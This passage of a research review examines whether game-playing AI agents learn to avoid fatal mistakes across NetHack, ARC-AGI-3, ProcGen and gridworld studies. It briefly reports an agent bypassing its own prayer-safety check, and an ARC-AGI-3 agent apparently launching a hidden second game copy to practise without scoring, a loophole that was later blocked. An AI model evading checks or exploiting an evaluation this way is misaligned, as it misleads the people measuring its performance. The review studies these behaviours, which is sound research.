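| Reflexion | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| GRPO | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| EvoTest | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The agent without learning scored about the same on all 50 attempts, so neither prior knowledge nor practice within a single attempt explains the gains. He et al. argue that an agent can learn more from a log of the attempt than from a reward, because a language model can read the log to find out what went wrong. EvoTest's advantage over GRPO shrank when both used Qwen3-32B, with EvoTest averaging 0.35 on three games and GRPO 0.31, so part of the gap in the table comes from the stronger models.

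These scores don't measure deaths, since an agent can also score more by finding a treasure sooner. In the researchers' main example of a repeated mistake, the agent keeps trying to go west where there is no exit, which is harmless. Detective is the most informative game here because several of its rooms kill the player immediately. An agent that averages 94% of the maximum score over 50 attempts can't have died in those rooms often, though it may have avoided some without ever dying there.

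EvoTest's written instructions mattered more than its records of past actions. In Detective, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.52 when the second model couldn't rewrite the instructions, and to 0.82 when the agent had no records. The AUC fell to 0.68 when EvoTest kept whichever version had scored highest. That agent sometimes adopted bad revisions after one lucky attempt, and its scores then dropped sharply. An agent with fixed weights can therefore also lose a useful lesson if a later edit replaces it. EvoTest reduces this risk by always keeping the previous version available.

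### Using past scores instead of advice

An agent can also store what followed each action, without an explanation of why. Li and colleagues' JitRL does this. After each attempt, a language model scores every action by how much it helped or harmed. For each action, JitRL adds up its score and the scores of later actions, giving later ones less weight, and stores this total, called the return, with the situation and the action.

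When the agent reaches a similar situation, JitRL retrieves up to ten of these records. It averages the returns of all of them, V(s), and of those with a particular action, Q(s, a), and uses the difference to change the model's preferences:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + βA(s, a)

Here z is the language model's score for the action before it converts its scores into probabilities, and β sets how strongly the records count. Suppose the agent has four records of the guard's doorway. It stepped through twice, with a return of −3 each time, and turned aside twice, with a return of 1 each time. The average return is −1, so A is −2 for stepping through and 2 for turning aside, and JitRL scales these to −1 and 1. If the model alone would step through 80% of the time and β is 1, JitRL lowers that probability to 35%.

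In the Jericho games, the weight of a later score halves with each step back in time, so a penalty ten steps ahead counts for only about a thousandth of its size. If the agent dies because it left a rope behind long before, the model that scores the actions has to penalize that early mistake directly. The model is instructed to judge an action by everything that followed, but the agent will learn the wrong lesson if the model penalizes the wrong action.

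Li and colleagues tested JitRL over 50 attempts in three of the games. All the agents in this table used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Average score / score in the last attempt | Library | Zork I | Zork III |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10.0 / 10 | 8.5 / 10 | 0.2 / 0 |
| Reflexion | 15.4 / 18 | 26.1 / 35 | 1.4 / 1 |
| EvoTest | 21.5 / 26 | 46.8 / 54 | 2.6 / 4 |
| JitRL | 25.9 / 30 | 53.0 / 69 | 3.1 / 5 |

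JitRL improved quickly over the first 10 to 15 attempts, and its lead then grew. Its last attempt at Library earned every available point.

Zork III provides the clearest example in these experiments of an agent later avoiding a fatal action. At a cliff, the model without stored records favored climbing straight down, which can end in a fatal fall. The records led it to tie a rope to the railing first, so its prior knowledge can't explain the change. But this is a single case, and Li and colleagues don't report how often the agent fell before or after the change.

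The records at the cliff show only that returns were higher after tying the rope than after climbing. They contain no information about what ropes or falls do, so this part of the agent works like a stored value. The language model may understand why a rope helps, but the agent's avoidance of the fall doesn't depend on that understanding.

Changing the model's preferences directly also worked better than putting the same records in its prompt. In a test on websites rather than games, agents completed 52.3% of tasks on one site with changed preferences and 48.4% with the records in the prompt. On another site, the figures were 57.6% and 54.6%. The agents evidently didn't always act on relevant information in their prompts.

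### Learning how to write the notes

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided how the agent should learn from an attempt. Lou and colleagues used a method called Meta-TTL to search for better ways for agents to learn. After each attempt, GPT-5 reads the full history and follows a text called the meta-prompt to write new instructions that replace the old ones. Meta-TTL tests changes to the meta-prompt and keeps those that make agents improve more over repeated attempts.

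The researchers developed the meta-prompt on Detective, Zork I and Temple, then tested it on those games and three others not used in development. Gemini 3 Flash played the games. Each session had only six attempts of at most 50 commands.

| Average score over six attempts | Detective | Zork I | Temple | Balances | Library | Zork III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 122.0 | 39.8 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
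| Reflexion | 101.3 | 41.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| EvoTest | 205.3 | 48.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| Meta-TTL | 252.7 | 50.3 | 8.2 | 13.7 | 15.3 | 2.9 |

Meta-TTL did best or tied for best in every game, and its scores rose the most from the first attempt to the last. Reflexion scored below the agent without learning in four of the six games, although it had clearly helped over 50 attempts in He and colleagues' tests. Its critiques may take more than six attempts to help, or may be less useful to a model that already plays fairly well.

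The finished meta-prompt contains no facts about particular games but a good deal of advice about death. GPT-5 should "treat known lethal or trapping transitions as prohibited" unless the agent has since obtained something that changes the situation. It should place each warning next to the junction where it applies and not assume that an unexplored exit is safe. If the agent ignored a warning, GPT-5 should remove nearby options and make the safe command stand out.

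A rival method, GEPA, produced a prompt that instead lists deadly places in Detective, including a restaurant and a drug house. This record of earlier deaths helped only slightly. When a small model wrote the instructions, agents in Detective scored 0.218 with GEPA, 0.198 with an untrained prompt and 0.235 with Meta-TTL on a learning-curve measure that gives later attempts more weight. The small model may not have passed on the warnings effectively.

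In one session of Balances, the agent encountered a trap and eventually solved it. Its scores over the six attempts were 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 and 25. In the second attempt, the agent flew to a cave on a winged horse and found a pair of scales holding coins. Taking coins off the scales trapped it inside. GPT-5 first suggested adding a silver coin to the left side and then suggested a spell, but both failed.

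GPT-5 then concluded from the log that the agent should replace the bronze coin with the silver one. The left side had become too light when the agent copied a scroll from it, and too heavy with the extra silver coin. The replacement worked in the fifth attempt. The agent lost no points for the two wrong guesses, because each new list of commands began with those that had already earned points.

The replacement is better evidence of a world model than the avoidance at the cliff, because GPT-5 predicted the effect of an action that the agent had not yet tried. But GPT-5 already had general knowledge of how scales work, and it learned from the failed attempts what was on these scales and what happened when the weights changed.

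### Forty rounds of NetHack

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, October 2026) followed note-keeping agents for longer and also examined what they did with their notes. The agents played chess, Go, Hex and the dungeon game NetHack, and could save Python programs, strategies and plain text. After each round of games, the model that had played them read the logs and revised its files, and an automatic check rejected revisions that didn't run.

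NetHack is the most relevant of the four games because the character can die. Six models each played ten games per round, from round 0 to round 40, for a total of 2,460 games. Every game took place in a new dungeon, so only general lessons could help, as in ForageWorld. The agents also received a guide written by an expert, so even in round 0 they may have known about dangers that had never killed them.

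| Model | Mean score, rounds 0–2 | Mean score, rounds 36–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,019 | 5,831 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

Claude Opus 5.5 nearly tripled its score and was the only model with a statistically reliable rise. It also started higher, scoring 2.6 to 25 times as much as the other models in round 0. Each model went through the 40 rounds only once. All models played the same ten games within a round, but the games changed from round to round, so some of the changes in score reflect easier or harder dungeons.

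Claude Opus 5.5 improved mostly in the early rounds, making 90% of its gain by round 11 according to a fitted curve. From round 10 on, its average score varied between 3,518 and 16,689. In round 10 it averaged 9,015, with 69% of the points coming from three games. In those games it followed a strategy from its first notes, which was to look for a digging tool to go deeper and, without one, to gain experience by killing monsters first. Later revisions mostly added safeguards after particular failures. These safeguards come closest to remembering what killed the agent, but scores did not clearly rise further while the model was adding them. The scores vary too much to reveal a small benefit, so the safeguards may still have prevented some deaths.

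More notes didn't guarantee better play. By round 10, Claude Opus 5 had saved 8,237 lines of program code, three times as many as Claude Opus 5.5, but its average score was only 1,919. Claude Opus 4.8 had 1,341 lines but ran its saved tools only about ten times per game, in 2% of the commands it gave to the computer.

Saved tools can also preserve a false belief. In one round-10 game, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a room whose only useful exit was an open door, which the text screen draws with the same character as some walls. Its route planner treated the door as a wall. The agent declared the level sealed, went back upstairs and finished with 119 points. Claude Opus 5.5 played the same game, and its navigation tool got stuck there too, but the model used one of NetHack's built-in travel commands to get past the door. It finished with 15,718 points, nearly all of them earned after that point.

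### A rule about prayer

In NetHack, prayer can restore a character's health, but only if the character is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a game-control program that blocked risky prayers, but the agent could bypass this check by sending keystrokes directly to the game.

In round 1, the agent's character had dug down to the eleventh level of the dungeon with almost no experience and had 3 of its 18 health points left. The agent prayed by sending raw keystrokes instead of using nhctl, the program with the check, and the character died with a score of 576. Afterward, the agent added the rule "Pray only via nhctl pray" to its notes.

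In round 10, a later copy of the agent followed the rule. It waited until the program allowed a prayer, with 8 of 94 health points left, and the prayer healed the character completely. The game ended with a score of 25,822. In later rounds, other copies still sometimes bypassed the check and died while praying.

When the agent died in round 1, it already knew that prayer could be dangerous, since its own program contained a check for that. This is a good example of an agent not acting on what it knows. The death led to a written rule to use the program every time, which only partly solved the problem.

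It's harder to say how much the rule helped, because Singh and colleagues don't report how often agents died from prayers before and after the model wrote it. The characters in the two games also differed greatly in strength, so the gap between 576 and 25,822 points is very weak evidence that the rule helped. Copying the agent just before a prayer and removing the rule from half of the copies would measure the rule's effect directly.

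### Learning to play board games

The study's board games have no deaths, but they allow a more precise analysis of repeated mistakes. In chess, each agent played 20 rounds against Stockfish, a strong chess program that the researchers weakened to various levels. The agents learned from some of their games, and the researchers scored them on separate games they could not review. A win counted as 100%, a draw as 50%, and a loss as 0%.

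In the harder of two chess settings, Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% in the last five rounds, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which hadn't improved in NetHack, rose from near 0% to 36.9%. In Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a small board, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 40% to 77.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 improved in Hex but got worse in Go. So how well a model learns from notes in one game doesn't reliably predict how well it will learn from them in another.

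Singh and colleagues also measure how efficiently an agent improves, which they call plasticity. They divide the gain in score by what the model's learning cost:

P = (S_T − S_0) / C_T

S_0 and S_T are the scores at the start and in round T, and C_T is the cost, up to round T, of the revisions and the games the agent learned from. The main version of the measure stops once a fitted curve has made 90% of its rise. Over the three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most per dollar, at 298 percentage points per $1,000, compared with 57 for Claude Fable 5, the best player.

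Some of these gains probably came from what the agents already knew. After its first games, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a chess engine, a program that searches ahead for good moves, and let it play from then on. The engine contains a world model of chess, since it can work out the position after any legal move. But the model had access to the rules of chess and the methods for searching ahead before it lost a game. Singh and colleagues didn't test agents that had the same time to revise their files but no results to learn from, so their study can't show how much of the improvement came from experience.

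In round 14, GPT-5.6 Sol's engine moved its queen too early in a certain opening, and the agent lost the game. The model then added the move to a list of moves to avoid in that exact position. When the position came up again two rounds later, the engine moved a knight instead. After the researchers removed the entry, later versions of the engine made the queen move again. This is stronger evidence than the rope or the prayer, because removing the note changed the engine's choice. The entry is limited to one position, which is the opposite weakness to that of notes that agents apply too widely.

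### Missing notes, unused notes and notes that fail

Singh and colleagues divide agents' mistakes into three classes to find out why agents keep making them. Either the agent had no note or tool that covered the mistake, or it had one and didn't use it, or it used one and failed anyway. An agent in the corridor might have no note about the guard, leave its note unread, or read it and still step into his line of fire. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified the mistakes, counting a note or tool as used only if the logs showed the agent reading or running it. The researchers applied these classes to chess, Go and Hex but not to NetHack. By the same standard, the agents that bypassed the prayer check would fall into the second class.

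In chess, the weaker learners often ignored their notes. GPT-5.6 Luna used none in about 98% of the moves for which it had something relevant, Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 87%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 51% and GPT-5.5 in 28%. The figure was only 2% to 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5). These four also made fewer mistakes, about 0.16 per relevant move compared with 0.38 for the others. When they did make a mistake, they were using a relevant note or tool 83% to 99% of the time, so more reminders to consult the notes would help them very little.

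In Go and Hex, mistakes were spread over all three classes. In many of the cases where the agent had no suitable note, it did have notes that were generally relevant. A file with plenty of advice about Go may still lack the warning needed in a particular position.

Agents can also start to use notes and tools less often after they have worked well. In the harder chess setting, GPT-5.5 used its saved tools for 96% to 100% of relevant moves in rounds 2 to 8, but for only 32% to 50% from round 9 on, although the tools hadn't changed. This resembles forgetting, but the model's weights were fixed and its notes and tools were available in every game.

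GPT-5.5 also repeated one mistake despite accumulating warnings against it. From round 5 on, its notes and programs ruled out capturing a certain pawn with a knight when the opponent could recapture. But its program used a list of prepared opening moves before it ran any of these checks. In round 20, the list still contained the bad capture, and the agent played it and lost the game. The notes alone would have suggested that the agent had learned to avoid the mistake.

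An agent can use its notes regularly and with apparent success without getting better results. Over 20 rounds of Go, the share of relevant moves at which Claude Opus 4.8 used a note and made no identified mistake rose from around 60% to 93%. Its score fell from 40% to between 10% and 25% over the same rounds. Its notes may have covered moves that mattered little to the outcome, or the analysis may have missed the mistakes that lost the games.

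## Recorded play in unfamiliar puzzle games

The agents in the chess and NetHack studies knew most of the rules and many of the dangers before their first game. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and records each move of the AI runs, along with the text the models write as they play.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Players get no instructions and have to work out even the goal. Ten people tried each game, and at least two of them completed every level without having seen the game before. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the foundation withholds the rest for testing.

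Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine its rules with new ones in a new layout. A route that worked on level 1 won't work on level 2, but a rule such as "red blocks are deadly" usually still holds. An agent that remembers this rule should be able to avoid red blocks on later levels without touching one again.

### What an agent has left after a loss

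A failed attempt ends in a state called GAME_OVER. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the only valid action is then RESET, which restarts the current level. The level always starts in the same state and involves no chance, so an agent that repeats its actions exactly will die in the same way.

ARC Prize's *execute simple action 3*, another page of the documentation, lists what the agent receives after each action: the latest picture or short animation, the progress so far, and whether the game continues. This does not include the reason for a loss, so the agent has to work out whether it touched something deadly or ran out of moves.

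A death also lowers the score. If a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap for agents that beat the human figure. Suppose h is 20. An agent that dies after 15 actions, resets, and then wins in 20 has used 36 actions and scores 31%. If it dies the same way twice before winning, it scores 15%.

How much a model remembers of its death depends partly on the harness, the software that connects it to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept the moves and the model's brief notes, but dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most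 42 pictures. It could therefore forget a death within about 40 moves unless it kept writing the lesson down.

### An analysis of 160 replays

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, covers 160 replays of games played by two language models. The analysts wrote down a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. They then looked for patterns across games and checked the findings by hand. They describe three kinds of error but don't give a count for each.

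The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 found by step 4 that one key turned a container, and by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern and scored 0%. The second kind of error was to mistake the game for one the model knew. GPT-5.5 played ls20, which is about key combinations, as if it were Breakout.

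The third kind matters most for retention, because the model won one level and then failed the next. Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the second required the player to match shapes and push objects. By then the model had come to believe that it should "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered.

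In ar25, Opus 4.7 correctly recognized by step 4 that the game mirrored its movements, and it won the first level. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror line, but it then invented rules about punching holes and flipping the picture, and got no further. If the harness had the same memory limit in May as in July, Opus could no longer see the pictures from step 4 long before it reached step 227.

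In ka59 the agent held a false rule from the start, while in ar25 the agent replaced a true rule with a false one. Counting completed levels would not distinguish these cases, since both runs stopped after one level.

The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one theory and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In ka59, for instance, it identified the two targets and the second character it could switch to, but made no plan based on them.

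The analysis does not separate deadly rules from other rules. ARC Prize doesn't report how often the models died or whether they died twice in the same way, and none of the errors it describes in detail involves a hazard. The replays show that a model can lose or distort a rule between levels. A rule about death might be easier to keep, because GAME_OVER is a clear signal, or harder to learn, because the attempt ends before the agent can investigate.

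### Newer scores and the effect of memory

On the games that ARC Prize keeps private, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. Later models scored much higher. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and GPT-6.2 had reached 100% by November 17, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

The newest scores depend heavily on what the harness preserves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and summarizes long conversations instead of cutting them off. The other models' figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except Fable 5.2's higher score, which is from ARC Prize's results page and presumably used an adapter.

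| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

OpenAI had tested the same kind of change on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. When its researchers kept the model's reasoning and summarized old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. The model was the same in both tests, so the change in memory must have caused most of the gain. OpenAI does not give separate scores for keeping the reasoning and for summarizing the messages.

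GPT-6 Astra may have benefited more from a better record of what had happened than from keeping its private reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, which presumably left little reasoning to carry over.

None of these scores counts deaths, but they put an upper limit on how often the best models could have repeated one. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, including actions in failed attempts. ARC Prize also observed that the model wrote down the games' rules as logical statements in its own shorthand and used them to track the game and plan.

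### A world model written as a program

Other agents write the rules as a program they can run. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built one on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its world model is a set of Python files that start as empty templates, and the agent fills them in as it plays.

The program has four parts. The first reconstructs a level's starting state from the first picture, the second computes what each action changes, the third draws the resulting picture, and the fourth searches for a winning sequence of actions. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%.

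The second part might look like this in a simple game:

```
def world_model_engine(state, action):
    new_state = move_player(state, action)
    if touches(new_state["player"], new_state["red_blocks"]):
        return new_state, "GAME_OVER"
    if new_state["player"] == new_state["exit"]:
        return new_state, "LEVEL_COMPLETED"
    return new_state, "RUNNING"
```

Anyone can read the rule in the third and fourth lines: touching a red block ends the attempt. Suppose the agent wrote those lines after its first attempt, which ended when it touched a red block on its 20th action. To test the rule, a checking program replays the recorded actions through the model. The model predicts that play continues for 19 actions and ends on the 20th, which matches the record.

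But a rule that every attempt ends after 20 actions would match it too. If the agent avoids red blocks on its second attempt and is still playing after 25 actions, the checking program will reject the 20-action rule and keep the one about blocks, without the agent having to die again.

On level 2, the agent reads the positions of the new red blocks from the first picture and keeps the same rule. The planner discards every route through a red block, although the agent has never touched one on this level. If the blocks on level 2 are harmless, the agent may not find out because it avoids them, which is known as the hot stove effect.

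A world model has to be more accurate to pass the check than to support successful avoidance. For every step before the end of an attempt, the program must reproduce every cell of the settled picture. If a guard walks around the level, the program must get each of his recorded positions right. But on the last step of a fatal attempt, it only has to predict that the game ends. Passing the check shows only that the model fits what the agent has already seen.

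Rodionov's agent could also test its model during play. A helper program carried out a plan one action at a time, compared each new picture with the model's prediction, and stopped at the first difference. But the agent could bypass this helper, just as Claude Opus 5.5 could bypass its prayer check in NetHack.

### Does the agent need the program?

In July 2026, Rodionov compared four versions of the agent in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* to find out which parts of this design helped. The first had to describe its world model only in words. The second also had to maintain it as a program, in any form. The third received repeated requests to simplify that program, and the fourth also had to use the four-part format and check its predictions against the record.

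After every GAME_OVER, all four versions of the agent received the same request to examine the last step and consider whether the failure had a simple explanation that might hold on other levels. Since every version got this request, the study doesn't show how much reflecting on a death helped.

Each version played the 25 public games once with each model and setting. The table shows the average scores in percent.

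| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with checks scored highest in every row, though sometimes only narrowly. By Rodionov's measure, it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the version with words only. Requiring a program but no checks lowered the score in three of the four rows. Using a stronger model or more reasoning usually changed the score more than the choice of version did.

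Rodionov then tested updated forms of the first and last versions with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning effort, both completed all 183 levels. The words-only version scored 95.97% and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The checked version scored 98.77% but used more than three times as much computation. At the next lower effort, the checked version still completed every level, while the words-only version left five unfinished.

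So a strong agent can do well in these games without keeping its world model as a program. All four versions had a world model of some kind, so the study compares the forms it took and doesn't show that an agent can do well without one. Even the first version had to write its model down in words, and it could also run short Python programs at any time.

There are other reasons for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games did, so its training data may have included material about them. Each version also played each game only once per setting, and single runs can go badly wrong. On one game, the checked version with GPT-5.5 scored 4.76% at extra-high reasoning effort but 85.93% at a lower effort. Because Rodionov introduced the checks together with a fixed format and extra tools, the checks may not fully explain the scores in the last column.

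### What a recording can and cannot show

Recordings are good evidence of what an agent did. Every attempt at a level starts from the same state, so an analyst could count how often the agent repeated a fatal move and how often, on later levels, it touched the kind of object that had killed it. Neither ARC Prize nor Rodionov reports these counts, but Rodionov has released the complete records of the four-version study, including the world models the agents wrote.

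Recordings are much weaker evidence of why an agent did something. In ARC Prize's replays, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect in ar25 but didn't build a plan on it, and it mistook cd82 for a game about sand. In Rodionov's comparison, the same model completed every level of both games in all 16 of its runs. Someone who saw only the replays might conclude that GPT-5.5 couldn't learn these rules. Rodionov's agents had files, Python, a continuing conversation and more attempts, and the comparison doesn't show which of these led to the better results.

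OpenAI's experiment suggests that lost memory was part of the problem, but it tested a later model. The result may also be less relevant to Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. Opus 4.7 may therefore have kept more of its earlier reasoning than GPT-5.5 did.

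The models' written reasoning isn't conclusive either, because a model can write down a correct rule and then act for some other reason. For GPT-5.5, the normal tests returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize analyzed separate runs in a mode designed to make the model describe its thinking more explicitly. That mode may have changed how it played.

A recording can also leave out the experience that taught the agent to avoid a danger. While developing his first agent, Rodionov found an old run in which it had apparently started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. An agent that did this could die in the copy and then avoid the same danger in the official game, appearing to have foreseen the danger. Rodionov blocked this loophole and excluded the results from before the fix.

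To find out whether an agent avoids a danger because it remembers a death, an experimenter would have to change what the agent remembers, as in the test suggested for the prayer rule. Here, the experimenter would copy the agent just after a GAME_OVER and delete every trace of the death from half of the copies.

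## Whether avoidance carries over to new situations

An agent that has learned to avoid the guard behind the second doorway will eventually reach a level where the danger is different in some way. What it needs to know there depends on what has changed.

| What has changed | Example | What the agent should do | What it must have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The place | The guard stands behind the third doorway | Avoid the third doorway | That the guard is the danger, not the doorway |
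| The appearance | The guard wears another uniform | Avoid him | Which features all guards share |
| The kind of hazard | A dog attacks anyone who steps through | Avoid the dog | What dangerous things have in common |
| Whether it is still dangerous | The guard's gun is empty | Walk through | Why it was avoiding the guard |

The agent is likely to avoid too much if the guard has become harmless, and too little in the other cases. Most tests concern new places, because a level generator can move objects around endlessly. Tests with a completely new kind of hazard seem to be rare.

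### Lava on unfamiliar maps

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested whether agents avoid a known danger in a new place. Each map was a 5 × 5 grid with one lava cell and one goal. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for entering the lava, and an episode ended without reward after 50 steps. They trained DQN agents on a fixed set of maps, then froze the agents' weights and gave them one attempt at each unseen map.

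Agents that performed perfectly on their training maps still walked into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 maps. In one version of the task the agent saw the whole map, and in the other it saw only the cells around it and uncovered the rest as it moved. Agents that saw the whole map reached the goal more often but entered the lava about as often as those with the partial view, so the deaths weren't just due to lava being out of sight. The agents had probably learned what to do on particular maps without learning a general rule that red lava cells are deadly.

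Two additions reduced the deaths. The first was an ensemble of nine networks, trained separately from different starting weights. The agent averaged their value estimates. If eight networks value a step into the lava at −0.6 and one wrongly values it at 0.9, the average is about −0.43, so the agent stays out. Averaging can't help if most of the networks make the same mistake.

The second addition was a danger classifier, trained on every recorded action to predict whether it would lead straight into lava. During the test, it blocked any action it rated too dangerous, and the agent tried its next-best action instead. With more than 100 training maps, this agent died less often than plain DQN but also reached the goal less often, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe actions. Kenton and colleagues regarded running out of time as an acceptable failure, so by their standard the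 drop in deaths was worth reaching the goal less often.

### When the danger is several steps away

The same study used a simplified version of CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle. The researchers trained five agents with PPO on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents' choices gave a slight improvement with 10 training levels, but overall the ensembles did no better than a single agent.

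Kenton and colleagues suspect that the delay between mistake and death explains the difference. In the grid, the fatal action is the step into the lava. In CoinRun, the agent makes its mistake when it jumps, and it lands in the lava a few steps later because it can't change course in the air. A classifier that looks only at the last action before a death would learn that falling is dangerous, but by then the agent can't avoid the lava. To avoid a fatal jump, the agent has to connect the lava ahead with where the jump will end, even for gaps it has never seen.

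They then tested whether the agent could at least predict its own death and call for help. The warning signal combined the average of the five agents' value estimates with how much they disagreed:

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation, and α and β are their weights. On 1,000 new levels, the signal predicted deaths much better one step ahead than ten steps ahead. Disagreement between the agents was most useful for short-range warnings after training on only 10 levels. But an agent one step from the lava may already be in the air, so the most reliable warnings probably come too late to save it.

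### Newer tests on generated levels

Agents trained on a few hundred levels still often do poorly on new ones. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight games from ProcGen, a collection that includes CoinRun. Keshari then tested each agent on 100 unseen levels, with both a stochastic and a deterministic policy, and compared the agents' scores with those of random play.

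| Average score on unseen levels | Random play | Trained agent, actions drawn at random | Trained agent, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In CoinRun, where a coin is worth 10 points, the trained agent reached the coin on about 57% of unseen levels when it sampled actions according to its learned probabilities, compared with about 33% for random play. When the agent always took its most probable action, it was no longer clearly better than random play, possibly because it kept repeating moves that didn't work, while some randomness would eventually have got it past the obstacle. Any test of avoidance on new levels therefore has to specify how the agent picks its actions. Keshari found that nine of eleven published ProcGen codebases that test on unseen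 levels never explicitly set the method for choosing actions when testing.

In Heist, a longer training run raised the agent's score on its training levels to nearly twice that of random play, but its score on unseen levels didn't improve. These scores don't count deaths. Keshari also used a small training budget, so the scores reflect that budget more than the limits of the method.

Agents trained on far more levels do learn to get past obstacles they have never seen. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents on about 100 million CoinRun levels, always with the coin at the far end. When the researchers put the coin in the middle of unseen levels, the agents typically ran past it and reached the end. Their ability to survive carried over, even though they were no longer doing what the game rewarded.

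ProcGen changes textures as well as layouts, so it mixes new places with new appearances. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) deals with new labels more directly. Its agents follow instructions such as "avoid blue and green until you reach yellow". They can follow instructions with symbols they never saw in training, because the method encodes whether to reach or avoid a zone rather than the zone's symbol. But the agents don't have to recognize a disguised hazard, because the instruction identifies what is dangerous.

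A danger can also look the same while the actions that lead to it change. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) simulates diabetes treatment, where an agent recommends insulin doses and meals. Low blood sugar is dangerous for every patient, but a dose that is safe for one can harm another because of differences in metabolism that the agent can't observe. The paper tests eight methods designed to respect safety limits. Policies that met the limits on their training patients often broke them on new patients.

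For the stronger methods, adding a model that forecast a patient's blood sugar for each dose the policy was considering raised the time patients spent in the safe range by 13% to 14%. The system made doses with a dangerous forecast less likely. The model adjusted to each patient from recent measurements, while the policy's weights stayed fixed. This suggests that an agent can carry avoidance to new conditions more easily if it can predict consequences. However, some of the gain may have come from fixed emergency rules in the same system, such as giving carbohydrates when blood sugar falls very low.

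### Collecting shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues also tested what happens when a danger disappears. In Monster Gridworld, the agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters around and apples once the monsters are gone.

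The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but trained agents often destroy all of them soon after. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

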